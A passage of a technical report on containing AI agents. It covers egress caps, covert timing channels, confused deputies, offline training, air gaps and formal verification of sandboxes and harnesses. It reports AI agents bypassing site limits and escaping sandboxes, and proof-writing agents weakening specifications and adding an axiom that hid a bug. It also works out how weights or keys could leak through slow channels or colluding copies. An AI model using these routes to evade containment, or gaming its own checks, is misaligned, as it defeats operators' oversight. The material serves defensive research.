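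The table applies the bound to four secrets. The sizes of the salary record and the source code are illustrative.

| Secret | At 1 bit per second | At 1 kilobit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key (256 bits) | 4 minutes 16 seconds | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |
| One salary record (1 kilobyte) | 2.2 hours | 8 seconds | Under a second | Under a second |
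| Payroll source code (50 megabytes) | 12.7 years | 4.6 days | 6.7 minutes | Under a second |
| Model weights (1 terabyte) | About 250,000 years | About 250 years | 93 days | 2.2 hours |

Limiting egress, meaning data leaving a protected environment, is a good defence for model weights. If outgoing traffic is held to a megabit per second, stealing a terabyte takes about three months, which gives the operator time to notice. At a gigabit per second, it takes just over two hours. These times are shorter if the thief can compress the weights or use several routes at once. A thousand sandboxes limited to a kilobit per second each can together send as much as one limited to a megabit per second.

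The same limit does almost nothing to protect a key, a password, an individual personal record or a short description of a valuable method. Even a cap of one bit per second, which is lower than any practical cap on network traffic, would let the key out in under five minutes. A ten-page account of a training technique might come to 30 kilobytes, which takes four minutes to send at a kilobit per second.

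Small secrets need other protection. The surest is to keep them out of the sandbox, as Airlock does by giving the agent fake credentials. Another is to make them expire quickly. A key that expires after two minutes is useless to someone who needs more than four minutes to receive it, but this helps only against very slow channels.

The payroll agent's virtual machine never holds the model's weights, so a cap on outgoing data protects them only if it is on the network around the accelerator servers. An operator can't set that cap below what paying customers use, and the model's output to them could in principle carry the weights out. A token chosen from a vocabulary of about 65,000 carries at most 16 bits, so servers that together produce a million tokens per second could in principle emit 16 megabits per second, or a terabyte in just under six days. Readable text carries much less than the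 maximum, and the output of a commercial service goes to many customers, whom a thief would have to impersonate or recruit.

AI companies restrict outbound traffic, or egress. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April the company began setting its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. OpenAI lists egress controls among its layers of security, along with access controls, hardened infrastructure and monitoring. A default block reduces the number of openings because engineers must justify each destination, but it does not by itself limit how much passes through the openings they approve.

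### Timing channels through shared hardware

Two virtual machines on one server have separate kernels and separate memory, but they often share a processor cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A busy program in one machine can push the other machine's data out of the cache, which makes the other machine's next access take longer. A program can therefore send a signal by alternating between busy and idle, and a program in the other machine can receive it by timing its own work. This can happen even when the hypervisor works as intended and neither program reads the other's memory.

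Other activity on the server makes such signals unreliable. Lampson had already pointed out that noise doesn't close the channel, because a suitable encoding gets the message through as long as the effect is not zero. Information theory gives the loss exactly. If noise makes the receiver misread a fraction p of yes-or-no signals, and the errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, each signal carries at most

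1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose the sender can send 100 one-bit signals per second, which gives a capacity of 100 bits per second without errors. If the receiver misreads 40% of the signals, each still carries 0.029 bits, so the capacity is 2.9 bits per second and a 256-bit key gets through in about a minute and a half. At a 49% error rate, barely better than guessing, the key takes about two and a half hours. Adding noise is therefore a reasonable way to protect something large, but not a key.

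OpenAI tested for such channels in late September 2026, during a pause in training its most capable models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that agents in separate small virtual machines exchanged test secrets through the cache, and that other tests found channels through shared storage, processor time and a certificate cache. The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests, because in most of the tests OpenAI had pointed the agents at the channel or given them a protocol, and most of the channels were slow. However, Tom's Hardware also cites a 2017 experiment in which a cache channel between two rented Amazon machines was fast enough for a remote login session.

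A channel of this kind needs a cooperating receiver. An agent that shares a server with strangers' programs has none, unless an attacker has rented space on the same server. But when a company runs hundreds of copies of one agent, two copies may share a server, and the receiving copy may have wider network access.

The complete remedy is to stop sharing hardware, but that is expensive. If four programs take turns in fixed time slots, so that none can detect whether the others are busy, each gets a quarter of the processor even when the other three have nothing to do. Splitting a cache four ways has the same drawback. The Airlock tests showed that an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, so a processor core reserved for it would mostly sit idle. A company that gives every agent a whole server also loses the main economic advantage of small virtual machines, which is that one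 server can hold a great many of them.

A cheaper compromise is to let machines share a server only if they have the same permissions. If every agent on a server is barred from the internet, a signal between two of them does not reach the internet by that route, although they can still share what they know. Another approach is to monitor for the collusion itself. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI added checks to its monitoring systems that look for models trying to collaborate. Such checks may catch a channel in use, but they do not change its capacity.

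### The confused deputy

Openings can also lead to helpers, which are programs outside the sandbox that do things the agent is not allowed to do itself. A helper becomes a confused deputy when someone with little authority gets it to use its greater authority on their behalf. In the textbook example, a compiler on a shared computer has permission to write to the billing file because it records each use there. A user without that permission asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills without either of them breaking a file system rule.

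In the payroll example, suppose the company replaces the agent's connection to the public registry with an internal package service. The agent can reach only this service, which fetches packages from the internet. The sandbox's firewall allows the agent's requests because they go to a permitted address, and the company's outer firewall allows the service's requests because the service has permission to access the internet. If someone can make the service fetch something other than a package, the agent can use the internet even though both firewalls are enforcing their rules correctly.

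Lampson's transitivity rule covers this case, because the company would have to confine the package service or trust it not to help the agent leak data. A service with a flaw does not merit that trust, even if it isn't malicious. Any of its code that the agent can influence becomes part of the trusted computing base, even if the company thinks of the service as a convenience for installing software. In *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), GitLab, which sells software development tools, concludes that a list of permitted destinations also gives the agent the reach of any destination it can take over. People who write these lists usually consider only what data could leave through each destination.

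Some sandboxes need a helper to do what the sandboxed program cannot. gVisor's Gofer opens files for a kernel that is not allowed to open them, and Airlock's supervisor makes network connections for an agent that has no network card. Both check each request against a policy written for the sandboxed program, so the program does not get all of the helper's access. A general-purpose package service is harder to secure because its ordinary work is fetching things from elsewhere for whoever asks. The company can make it safer by restricting the service's connections to a few fixed sources, or safer still by filling it with packages beforehand and removing its outside access.

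### What gave way in the summer of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures of this part of containment within weeks of each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations relied on the false assumption that a package service would use its limited outside access only to fetch packages. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of 141,006 runs, describes a partner's test environment that had an internet connection although it was assumed to have none.

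OpenAI had provided the service so that models could install software, as the payroll company would. Its sandbox had also passed tests beforehand. The weakness was in the service and nobody had known about it, so a check of the sandbox's configuration would have found no problem.

Anthropic's failure was simpler, and testing a connection from inside the environment before the first run could have exposed it. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its evaluation partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation.

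The review of 141,006 runs covered those in which Anthropic believed the model could have obtained internet access, but a later Anthropic assessment disclosed that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents occurred in environments built by the same partner. The first three involved six runs, about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. That proportion does not measure how safe a connected environment is, because the total may include many runs in environments that were sealed.

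### Training on an offline copy of the web

OpenAI first responded by changing how its research systems depend on one another. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says that, for higher-risk workloads, compromising a single workload or supporting service must not be enough to give unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. At least two of the assumptions behind the guarantee must now fail before such access can occur.

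The rule works only to the extent that the two barriers are independent. If both rely on one login service, a flaw in that service opens both. The removal of potentially vulnerable shared services, another of the August changes, is therefore important. It also takes away storage through which separate sandboxes could exchange data. OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that an account holds even when it doesn't need them.

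These changes were slow and interrupted research. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each workload separately. In mid-August, a significant number were still waiting for engineers to move them to the new environments.

By late October, OpenAI had also removed live internet access for all frontier models during training. According to its statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), models can learn to browse, search and use applications in an "offline world", a cached version of the web. Engadget adds that agents keep their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments but may communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation.

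On the real web, even reading a page sends a request to an outside server, and a mistaken click can submit a form or change someone's data. When a model browses a stored copy instead, requests stay inside the company and mistakes affect only the copy. But the model can't get current information or see how live websites respond, which matters because OpenAI trains models for products that use live sites.

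Every agent can reach the offline copy of the web, so it needs the same scrutiny as a package service. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend attacking every service that a model could touch during training, such as the internet cache, to find its weaknesses, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In OpenAI's September tests, a certificate cache in the offline web set-up served as a channel.

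The models are "offline" in that they may not use the internet, but the research systems still have some outside connections. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication. These let the company see whether a training run is working, record what the models do and check who is logging in, and some of this relies on outside services. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* also reports the company's view that complete isolation is not currently feasible, because some monitoring and testing processes need external connections.

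Logs and monitoring help catch a misbehaving agent, but the services that carry them are also openings in the sandbox. When OpenAI set its own agents to attack the remaining services, they found vulnerabilities in almost every one that gave them limited forms of internet access, according to Business Standard. The company responded with patches and tighter network restrictions. It ran these tests during a pause in frontier training that began after a run on 20 September got out through a configuration error. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

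*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes the company as saying that it must always be able to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". The word "arbitrary" makes this a narrower promise than preventing every leak. For example, a slow channel through a metrics service might never let a model open a website but could still carry a key out of the sandbox.

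OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists barriers in place by November: sandboxes that restrict a model's privileges, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet. It also concludes from the July incident that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone.

The offline rule covers only one stage of development. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that once staff begin using a model for practical work, they can give it wider access to the internet and internal systems, and the company then relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring. An error that training failed to remove could therefore still affect systems outside the sandbox. Engadget reports that OpenAI intends to keep training offline until better safeguards justify broader access, without specifying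 the safeguards.

### Anthropic's limits

The practices Anthropic set out in August require cyber evaluations to run, by default, in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the interface through which the harness calls the model, and Anthropic wants the access keys for that interface kept outside the sandbox. When a test of a pre-release model needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that go out of scope.

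In October, after finding further unintended behaviour on live websites, Anthropic extended its internet cut-off to all internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company also discontinued some public evaluations or moved them offline. The restriction is to last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The company also plans to move its internal agents to central infrastructure with strong isolation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*.

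OpenAI's policy covers frontier training and most evaluation, while Anthropic's October measure covers internal evaluation. Training is harder to take offline than evaluation because it uses many different environments that researchers keep changing, while an evaluation's designers can often build all its targets in advance. OpenAI's restriction is more demanding in that respect. Both restrictions are temporary, and each ends when the company judges its own safeguards good enough, so outsiders have no fixed test for whether that condition has been met.

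### Air gaps and one-way links

With an air gap, no cable or radio link connects the protected computers to the outside. Rafe Pilling, who directs threat intelligence at a unit of the security company Sophos, told IT Brew that the kind of test OpenAI was running should be done in an environment completely air-gapped from the internet (*OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*).

The security argument for an air gap is strong. An air gap removes the network channel, so no flaw in a proxy, firewall or login service can reopen it. But staff must still bring in software and take out results, so data can cross on storage devices, and a model's output can still persuade the people who read it.

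UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, was unsure the added security would justify the overhead for a company that took it on alone. Research teams, he said, would in effect have to work inside the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer says in the same article that training runs need access to many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test environments. Each of those changes would have to cross the air gap by hand.

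A one-way link is a compromise between a network connection and an air gap. Its hardware can send data in only one direction, so no software flaw can make it carry data backwards. For example, an optical fibre can have a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other.

A one-way inward link could deliver packages and fresh copies of web pages without letting anything out. But ordinary downloads depend on replies, so the company would need software on the outer side to collect the files and software on the inner side to receive them without asking for missing pieces. Operators also could not see their logs from outside. A one-way outward link solves that problem and stops a model from exchanging messages with an outside server, but it leaves a channel for secrets. To ensure that no more than 1% of a terabyte of weights could leave in a year, the operator would have to cap the link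 at about 2,500 bits per second. That allows roughly one 300-character log line per second for the whole cluster, yet a key could still get out in a tenth of a second.

The case for an air gap is strongest for short tests of hacking ability, because developers often run them with the model's usual safeguards switched off and the test can supply its own targets. But the gap has to enclose the accelerators as well as the sandbox, since the harness must reach the model, and for a very large model that means setting aside expensive servers. For continuous training, with thousands of people changing the system, an offline copy behind several independent barriers seems more workable, provided the company treats each remaining connection as part of the trusted computing base.

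The payroll company can borrow the idea at much lower cost. It can copy the packages its software needs to an internal server that has no outside connection, and have the agent install them from there. The copies will go out of date, so someone has to check and refresh them, and a malicious package that gets past that check will still run inside the sandbox. With the internal server in place, the agent's only remaining outside connection is to the accelerator servers, which it needs.

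## Mathematical proofs of isolation

Engineers can prove mathematically that a small enough kernel or hypervisor is free of whole classes of flaw, instead of relying on tests. Researchers first did this for a complete general-purpose kernel in 2009, and Amazon put a partly verified hypervisor into commercial use in 2026.

### What it means to prove that code is correct

Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification, which is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the program should do. Testing can only try a selection of cases. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 10²² years to finish. A proof covers every input at once, just as algebra shows that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² without trying any numbers.

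Proofs about kernels and hypervisors also have to cover every possible sequence of operations. Suppose a hypervisor's specification requires that no page of memory ever belong to two virtual machines at once. When the hypervisor starts, no page has an owner, so the requirement is met. The engineer then shows for each operation that if the requirement is met before the operation, it is still met afterwards. An operation that assigns a page passes if it first checks that the page has no owner. The requirement is therefore met after any sequence of operations, including unusual ones that an AI searching for a flaw might try.

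A proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq or Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof. The proof is about a mathematical model of the code and the hardware. Even if the proof is valid, isolation can fail if the real machine behaves differently from the model, or if the specification doesn't match what its author wanted.

### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does only the most basic jobs, such as dividing up memory and passing messages, and leaves file systems and most device drivers to ordinary programs. This keeps it small enough to verify. The seL4 project counts about 10,000 lines of verified code, whereas Linux has tens of millions of lines.

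The central result, completed in 2009, is a proof of functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes and nothing else. The proof uses refinement, which involves showing that every step the C code can take corresponds to a step the specification allows. For some configurations, an automatic tool later showed that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so the compiler is no longer part of the trusted computing base. Other later proofs show that the kernel enforces integrity (no program changes data without authorisation) and confidentiality (no program obtains another's data without authorisation).

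The seL4 proof took a great deal of work for a program of its size. System Knowledge's *seL4 and capability kernels*, a set of technical notes, gives figures of about 21 person-years and 400,000 lines of proof, or roughly 40 lines for each line of code.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains outside. The proofs take for granted about 340 lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware itself. They also assume that no device writes directly to memory in a way that could overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels, such as a shared cache. Work on that gap continues. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, contributed to a proof that the kernel accesses only the memory addresses it should,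 which is one step towards verifying its defences against such channels.

The kernel's record since 2009 is good evidence that the proofs prevent defects in practice. The project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. Both kinds of code came from the same project, so the difference is harder to attribute to more careful programmers.

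The payroll company could not run its agent directly on seL4, because the agent's compilers and package manager need Linux, but it could run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4. On an ordinary Intel server, this would probably use seL4's support for multiple processor cores and for Intel's virtualisation hardware. The seL4 project lists both as unverified configurations in which people have found defects. An administrator must also set the system up correctly, since the integrity theorem doesn't apply to two components that have been allowed to write to each other's memory.

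### A verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud

Verified hypervisors are closer to what AI companies use. In 2021, researchers at Columbia University presented SeKVM, a slightly modified version of Linux's KVM, with a proof that it isolates virtual machines from one another, according to Eurasia Review's *The First Hacker-Resistant Cloud Software System* (2021). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced the Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026 on servers with its Graviton5 processors. InfoQ (2026) describes these servers as the first in a major public cloud to have formally verified hypervisor isolation in production.

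Amazon verified only a small part of its hypervisor, a new component described in *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025). This component sits beneath the rest of the hypervisor and controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can use. The rest of the hypervisor must go through it to access a customer's memory, processor state or devices. If the component works correctly, a flaw elsewhere in the hypervisor should therefore not expose a customer's data.

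The proofs, written in Isabelle/HOL, had about 260,000 lines at the announcement and about 330,000 according to a 2026 conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues. They cover functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The confidentiality property compares two runs that differ only in one virtual machine's private data. An observer outside that machine must see the same thing in both runs, except for information the rules allow the machine to release. Anything the payroll agent sends over an approved network connection would presumably count as released.

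Mulligan's announcement described the component as behaving correctly "for all operations", but later accounts are narrower. According to Chong and colleagues, the proofs cover the main operations for creating and managing virtual machines but only some of the code that handles memory faults. They do not yet cover the virtual interrupt controller or the management of devices on the PCI bus, such as network cards. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, adds that the proofs assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Until they do, outsiders have to rely on Amazon's description of the specification.

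These gaps are real, but the remaining assumptions are weaker than assuming that an entire hypervisor has no exploitable flaw. If the payroll agent ran on such a server, it could break into another customer's virtual machine through the verified operations only by exploiting a fault in the hardware, the compiler or the specification.

### Proving the harness instead of the AI

A verified hypervisor would still let the payroll agent delete its own copy of the source code or send it to a permitted address, because the harness, not the hypervisor, enforces rules about such actions. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) therefore set out to prove that a harness enforces its rules whatever the AI does. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, discussed earlier, has a similar theorem for a monitor that checks each proposed action.

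Moon and Varshney start by assuming nothing about the AI. They represent it as a havoc oracle, a procedure with no body that may return any value of a fixed type called Action. This type lists the kinds of action the harness accepts, such as reading a file or calling a tool, and their arguments. The proof has to hold for every sequence of actions, so it covers an AI that is confused, hostile or far more capable than any that exists.

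The next step is to describe the harness as a system that moves from state to state. In state *s*, the AI supplies an action *a*, and the harness emits an event *e* and moves to state *s′*. An event might be an actual file read. If the harness refuses the action, the event has no outside effect. The safety policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) that every step must satisfy.

There are two such descriptions, a simple specification and a more detailed account of how the harness operates. A refinement relation connects them by pairing states and events in one with states and events in the other. It must satisfy three conditions:

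1. The two starting states form a pair.
2. From any paired states, whenever the harness takes a step on action *a*, the specification can take a step on the same action, with a matching event and a paired state at the end.
3. If the specification's step obeys its policy, the harness's matching step obeys the harness's policy.

The theorem is that if the specification is safe for every possible sequence of actions, and the harness refines it, then every step of the harness is safe whatever chooses the actions. The proof starts with any run of the harness. The first condition gives a matching starting point, and the second lets us build a matching run of the specification step by step, using the same actions that the AI chose. That run is safe because the specification is safe for all sequences of actions, and the third condition implies that the harness's run is safe too.

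Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a harness framework of about 100 lines, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They proved that the harness reads files only under the workspace folder, calls only tools on an approved list and stops at a set number of steps. Dafny then generated the Python code that runs. PocketFlow accepted only four kinds of action, so the result shows that the method works on a very small harness. Commercial harnesses have many more tools and states.

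### Effects that bypass the checked interface

The theorem is about events in the formal description. To apply it to a working system, Moon and Varshney have to assume effect exclusivity, meaning that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the checked interface. They also have to trust the policy, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the AI's raw text into actions.

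Effect exclusivity fails for the payroll agent when it runs a test script, because the script's system calls bypass the harness. Moon and Varshney accept that a general-purpose tool such as a shell reduces the guarantee to whatever that tool allows. They recommend placing the verified harness inside a sandbox, and the sandbox would then have to contain the script.

In one ranking of safety methods, sandboxes offer at best empirical guarantees, based on testing. This is a fair description of containers and Firecracker, but seL4 and the Nitro Isolation Engine show that engineers can also formally verify parts of a sandbox. If a verified harness ran inside a virtual machine with verified isolation, there would be a proof for each boundary. The harness would control which tools the agent starts, and the hypervisor would prevent those tools from affecting other virtual machines. Neither proof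 would cover what a test script sends over the machine's network connection, so the network filter would need separate evidence that it works.

Moon and Varshney also argue that their guarantee does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is true of the theorem, which places no limit on the AI's ability, but less true of a deployed system, where a more capable AI is more likely to find any flaw in the code that interprets its text.

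### Properties of actions and properties of meaning

Suppose the company gives the payroll agent a tool that sends text messages to staff, and the policy is that the harness may send messages only to addresses on an approved list. The theorem fits this case well. Each action consists of an address and a text, and the harness checks the address before sending, so no sequence of actions can get a message to an address that isn't on the list.

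Now suppose the agent emails the payroll manager, whose address is approved, to say that the repair passed all its tests and is ready to use, when it actually failed two. The message satisfies the policy and the theorem is still true, but the manager installs faulty software and the company pays people the wrong amounts.

The policy can refer to a message's text as a string of characters, so it could limit the length or ban certain words. The message's truth depends on what the words mean and on facts outside the harness, so Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method.

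| Rule for the message tool | What it depends on | Can a proof about the harness cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Messages go only to approved addresses | The action | Yes |
| The agent sends at most ten messages per task | The action and a counter | Yes |
| No message contains a listed password | The exact characters | Yes, but the agent could encode the password or describe it |
| No message reveals anyone's salary | Meaning | No, except for particular forms of words |
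| Every message is true | Meaning and outside facts | No |

Engineers can sometimes turn a question of meaning into one about actions. For example, the harness could run the tests itself and put the result in a fixed field that the agent can't edit. A proof could then show that the field always matches what the test program returned. But the agent might have weakened the tests, and whether a changed test is still fair is again a question of meaning.

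The same limit appears in a proof about a whole operating system. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system, and proved what should appear on its console when a user types certain commands. They also proved that a user can run an unknown program in a sandbox without damaging the kernel, and that the program can change only files that were already open to it when it started. But once the program starts, the theorem allows any output on the console until the machine restarts, because the program can still print there and could imitate the system's prompt.

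### Errors in specifications

A specification can also be wrong about actions. As stated in the theorem, PocketFlow's file rule requires only that the text of the path of every file the agent reads start with the path of the workspace. If the workspace contains a link to a folder elsewhere, a file outside the workspace can have a path that meets this condition, unless other code resolves the link first. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption that the text of a path shows where the file is would be false.

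Moon and Varshney found a worse error in their own work. They used language models to write the specifications and checked the results in three ways, two of which involved deliberately damaging the proof to confirm that Dafny rejected it. In one trial, the agent was meant to open only documents on an approved list. The specification template had a field for tool calls but none for documents, and the language model left the tool-call field empty throughout. The resulting rule, that every recorded tool call was approved, was true because no tool calls were recorded. The specification passed all three checks and Dafny accepted the proof, but nothing restricted which documents the agent opened.

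This happened when the language model could see the harness's code while it wrote the safety rule. When Moon and Varshney withheld the code, the model used the tool-call field to represent documents, and the rule had real content. They had withheld the code to prevent a different error, in which a specification just describes what the program already does. They conclude that their checks are necessary but not sufficient.

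Writing a proof for a computer to check can expose mistakes. The supplement to *PerMIT* (2026), which proves that hostile text can't corrupt an agent's long-term memory in certain ways, lists specification errors found this way. It also lists ten differences between the formal model and the system.

### What changes when AI writes the proofs

Until recently, the labour required limited formal verification to a few small programs. As late as March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* used a theorem from seL4 to illustrate why language models struggled with such proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since verified xv6, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, in 102 days with AI agents writing the proofs. That figure is not directly comparable with seL4's 21 person-years, because the xv6 proof covers start-up code and assembly that seL4's leaves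 out, but does not show that one process cannot learn another's data, the property that matters most for keeping secrets.

Other projects report similar time savings. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes a 39,000-line proof about a programming language that took 27 working days with AI instead of an estimated five to six months. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Code system had verified the core encryption code behind the Signal messaging app in four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (Tom's Hardware) explains that the proof applies to the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

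Agents also make verified code easier to maintain. Any change to the code can break its proof, which used to be a strong reason not to verify software that changes often. Each time Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed xv6, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. A company that updates its harness every week could accept that delay.

It is safe to let an untrusted AI write a proof, because the proof assistant checks every step, but people still have to check the statement being proved. The Signal proof has about 6.5 million lines and rests on some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust, according to Libnanews' *Signal* (2026). The main theorem for xv6 also rests on about 26,000 lines out of 1.6 million, most of them a standard description of the processor. Using AI therefore leaves people to check about 0.4% of the Signal proof and 1.6% of the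 xv6 one, but 26,000 lines is still more than twice the size of seL4's verified code.

The agents that worked on xv6 show why people need to read those lines. Early in the project, they often changed a function's specification to make its proof easier. One agent missed a bug and added an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, that concealed it. The final theorem protected against many such changes because it could not be proved from specifications that were too weak, and a standard command lists every axiom it uses. But for a time, the theorem about surviving a power failure guaranteed nothing about recovering a user's files, because it assumed that the machine always restarted with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full, and they learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

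The description of the machine can be wrong too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the standard formal model of the RISC-V processor, which let one core accidentally restore memory access that another had just withdrawn. They also found that xv6 had worked in testing only because the emulator started in a different mode from the one the hardware standard requires. To check their own model, they compared it with the emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. Those comparisons are tests, so by the weakest-link rule, the claim that a real computer will behave as the theorem describes has at best been tested, not proved.

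People who work on verification agree about these limits more than the announcements might suggest. According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto*, Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind warned against letting AI write both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to sitting an exam you wrote yourself. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who helped verify seL4, warn that specifications written by AI can create a false sense of security, Inc. Russia reports. The same article quotes the head of the testing company Antithesis, which spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects in the verified code by testing it.

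The warning about goals matters especially for containment. If a capable AI drafts the safety policy for its own harness, the proof assistant will catch a false proof but not an omission in the policy. Someone at the payroll company still has to decide which addresses belong on the approved list and check that the specification covers the network.

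## Read-only code and what it prevents

A proof about a harness covers only the code that someone verified. If one of the payroll agent's commands rewrites the harness, the proof no longer applies to the program the company is running. Read-only protection prevents such changes as long as the agent cannot access whatever enforces it.

### Page permissions

A processor manages memory in pages, commonly of 4 or 16 kilobytes. For each page, the kernel keeps a page table entry with the page's physical location and a program's permissions to read it, write to it or execute it (run its contents as instructions). The processor checks these permissions on every access. If a program tries to write to a page without permission, the processor blocks the write and passes control to the kernel, which normally ends the program.

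The execute permission matters because instructions and data look alike in memory. Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, writes that someone attacking a flawed program has two tasks, first to divert the program from its normal course and then to make it do what the attacker wants. Attackers used to do the second by sending the program input that contained machine code and diverting the program to it. If the page holding the input is not executable, the processor won't run that code.

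The general rule, called W⊕X or "write xor execute", is that no memory page may be writable and executable at the same time, so a program cannot write to its code pages or execute its data pages. By the time Shacham wrote, OpenBSD, Windows and a patched version of Linux had adopted the rule, and AMD and Intel had added a permission bit to their processors to support it.

A rule that no page can be writable and executable at the same time does not by itself stop a program from running new machine code. On most systems, the program can write instructions to a page and then ask the kernel to make that page executable and no longer writable. To prevent this, the kernel has to refuse the request or check the page's contents first.

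### Who can change the permissions

The kernel can alter any entry in the page table. An attacker who takes over the kernel, as the Copy Fail flaw allowed, can therefore make any code page writable.

One remedy is to give the decision to a hypervisor. *Secure System Virtualization* (2020) describes a design in which Linux can't change its own page tables and must request each change from the hypervisor. The hypervisor forwards each request to a small monitor in a separate virtual machine, which checks the signature of any code the request would make executable. Because several page-table entries can refer to the same block of physical memory, the hypervisor also counts how many entries allow writing to each block and how many allow executing it. It rejects any request that would leave both counts above zero, so no block can be writable and executable at the same time.

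*Neverland* (2019) proposes using the processor to keep kernel code read-only. After the kernel loads its code, it locks those regions of memory, and the processor then blocks writes to them regardless of page permissions or the software's privilege level. This suits kernel code because it rarely needs to change after loading. Apple's protection is less absolute. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, a component called the Secure Page Table Monitor protects some of the kernel's records even after an attacker has taken over the kernel.

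Read-only protection does not hide the code. Windows 10 has a feature that stops programs from modifying kernel code, but *Hypervisor-Based Active Data Protection for Integrity and Confidentiality of Dynamically Allocated Memory* (2018) points out that the feature does not stop them from reading it.

### From signed code to read-only chips

Page permissions protect code only once it is in memory. Code on a disk needs separate protection, usually a signature. The developer computes a hash of the program and signs it with a private key, and the computer checks the signature before running the program. Verified boot applies the same check to start-up. A small program in permanent memory checks the first piece of software, which checks the kernel, and so on. This stops the machine from loading anything unapproved, whereas attestation only reports what the machine loaded.

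A system image is too large to hash in full at every start, so engineers often use a tree of hashes. A 4-gigabyte image, for example, divides into about a million blocks of 4 kilobytes. Each block has a 32-byte hash. These hashes are stored 128 to a block, and each of those blocks is hashed in turn. Above three levels of hash blocks is a single hash, which the developer signs. To check one block of the image, the system needs at most three blocks of hashes, and all the hashes together add less than 1% to the image's size.

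Signatures leave two gaps. Anyone who obtains the private key can approve new code, and an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. To close the second gap, the machine has to store the lowest version number it may accept.

Physical protection doesn't depend on a cryptographic key. Manufacturers can put code in read-only memory (ROM), which the processor cannot alter. A write-protect switch cuts off the signal a storage chip needs to accept a write, and some industrial controllers have a physical key for a similar purpose. The drawback is that someone has to go to the machine for every update.

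| Protection | What it keeps unchanged | Who or what can still change it |
|---|---|---|
| Page permissions | Code in memory | The kernel |
| Hypervisor monitor | Code in memory, including the kernel's | The hypervisor, or someone with the signing key |
| Code signing and verified boot | Code up to the moment it loads | Someone with the signing key |
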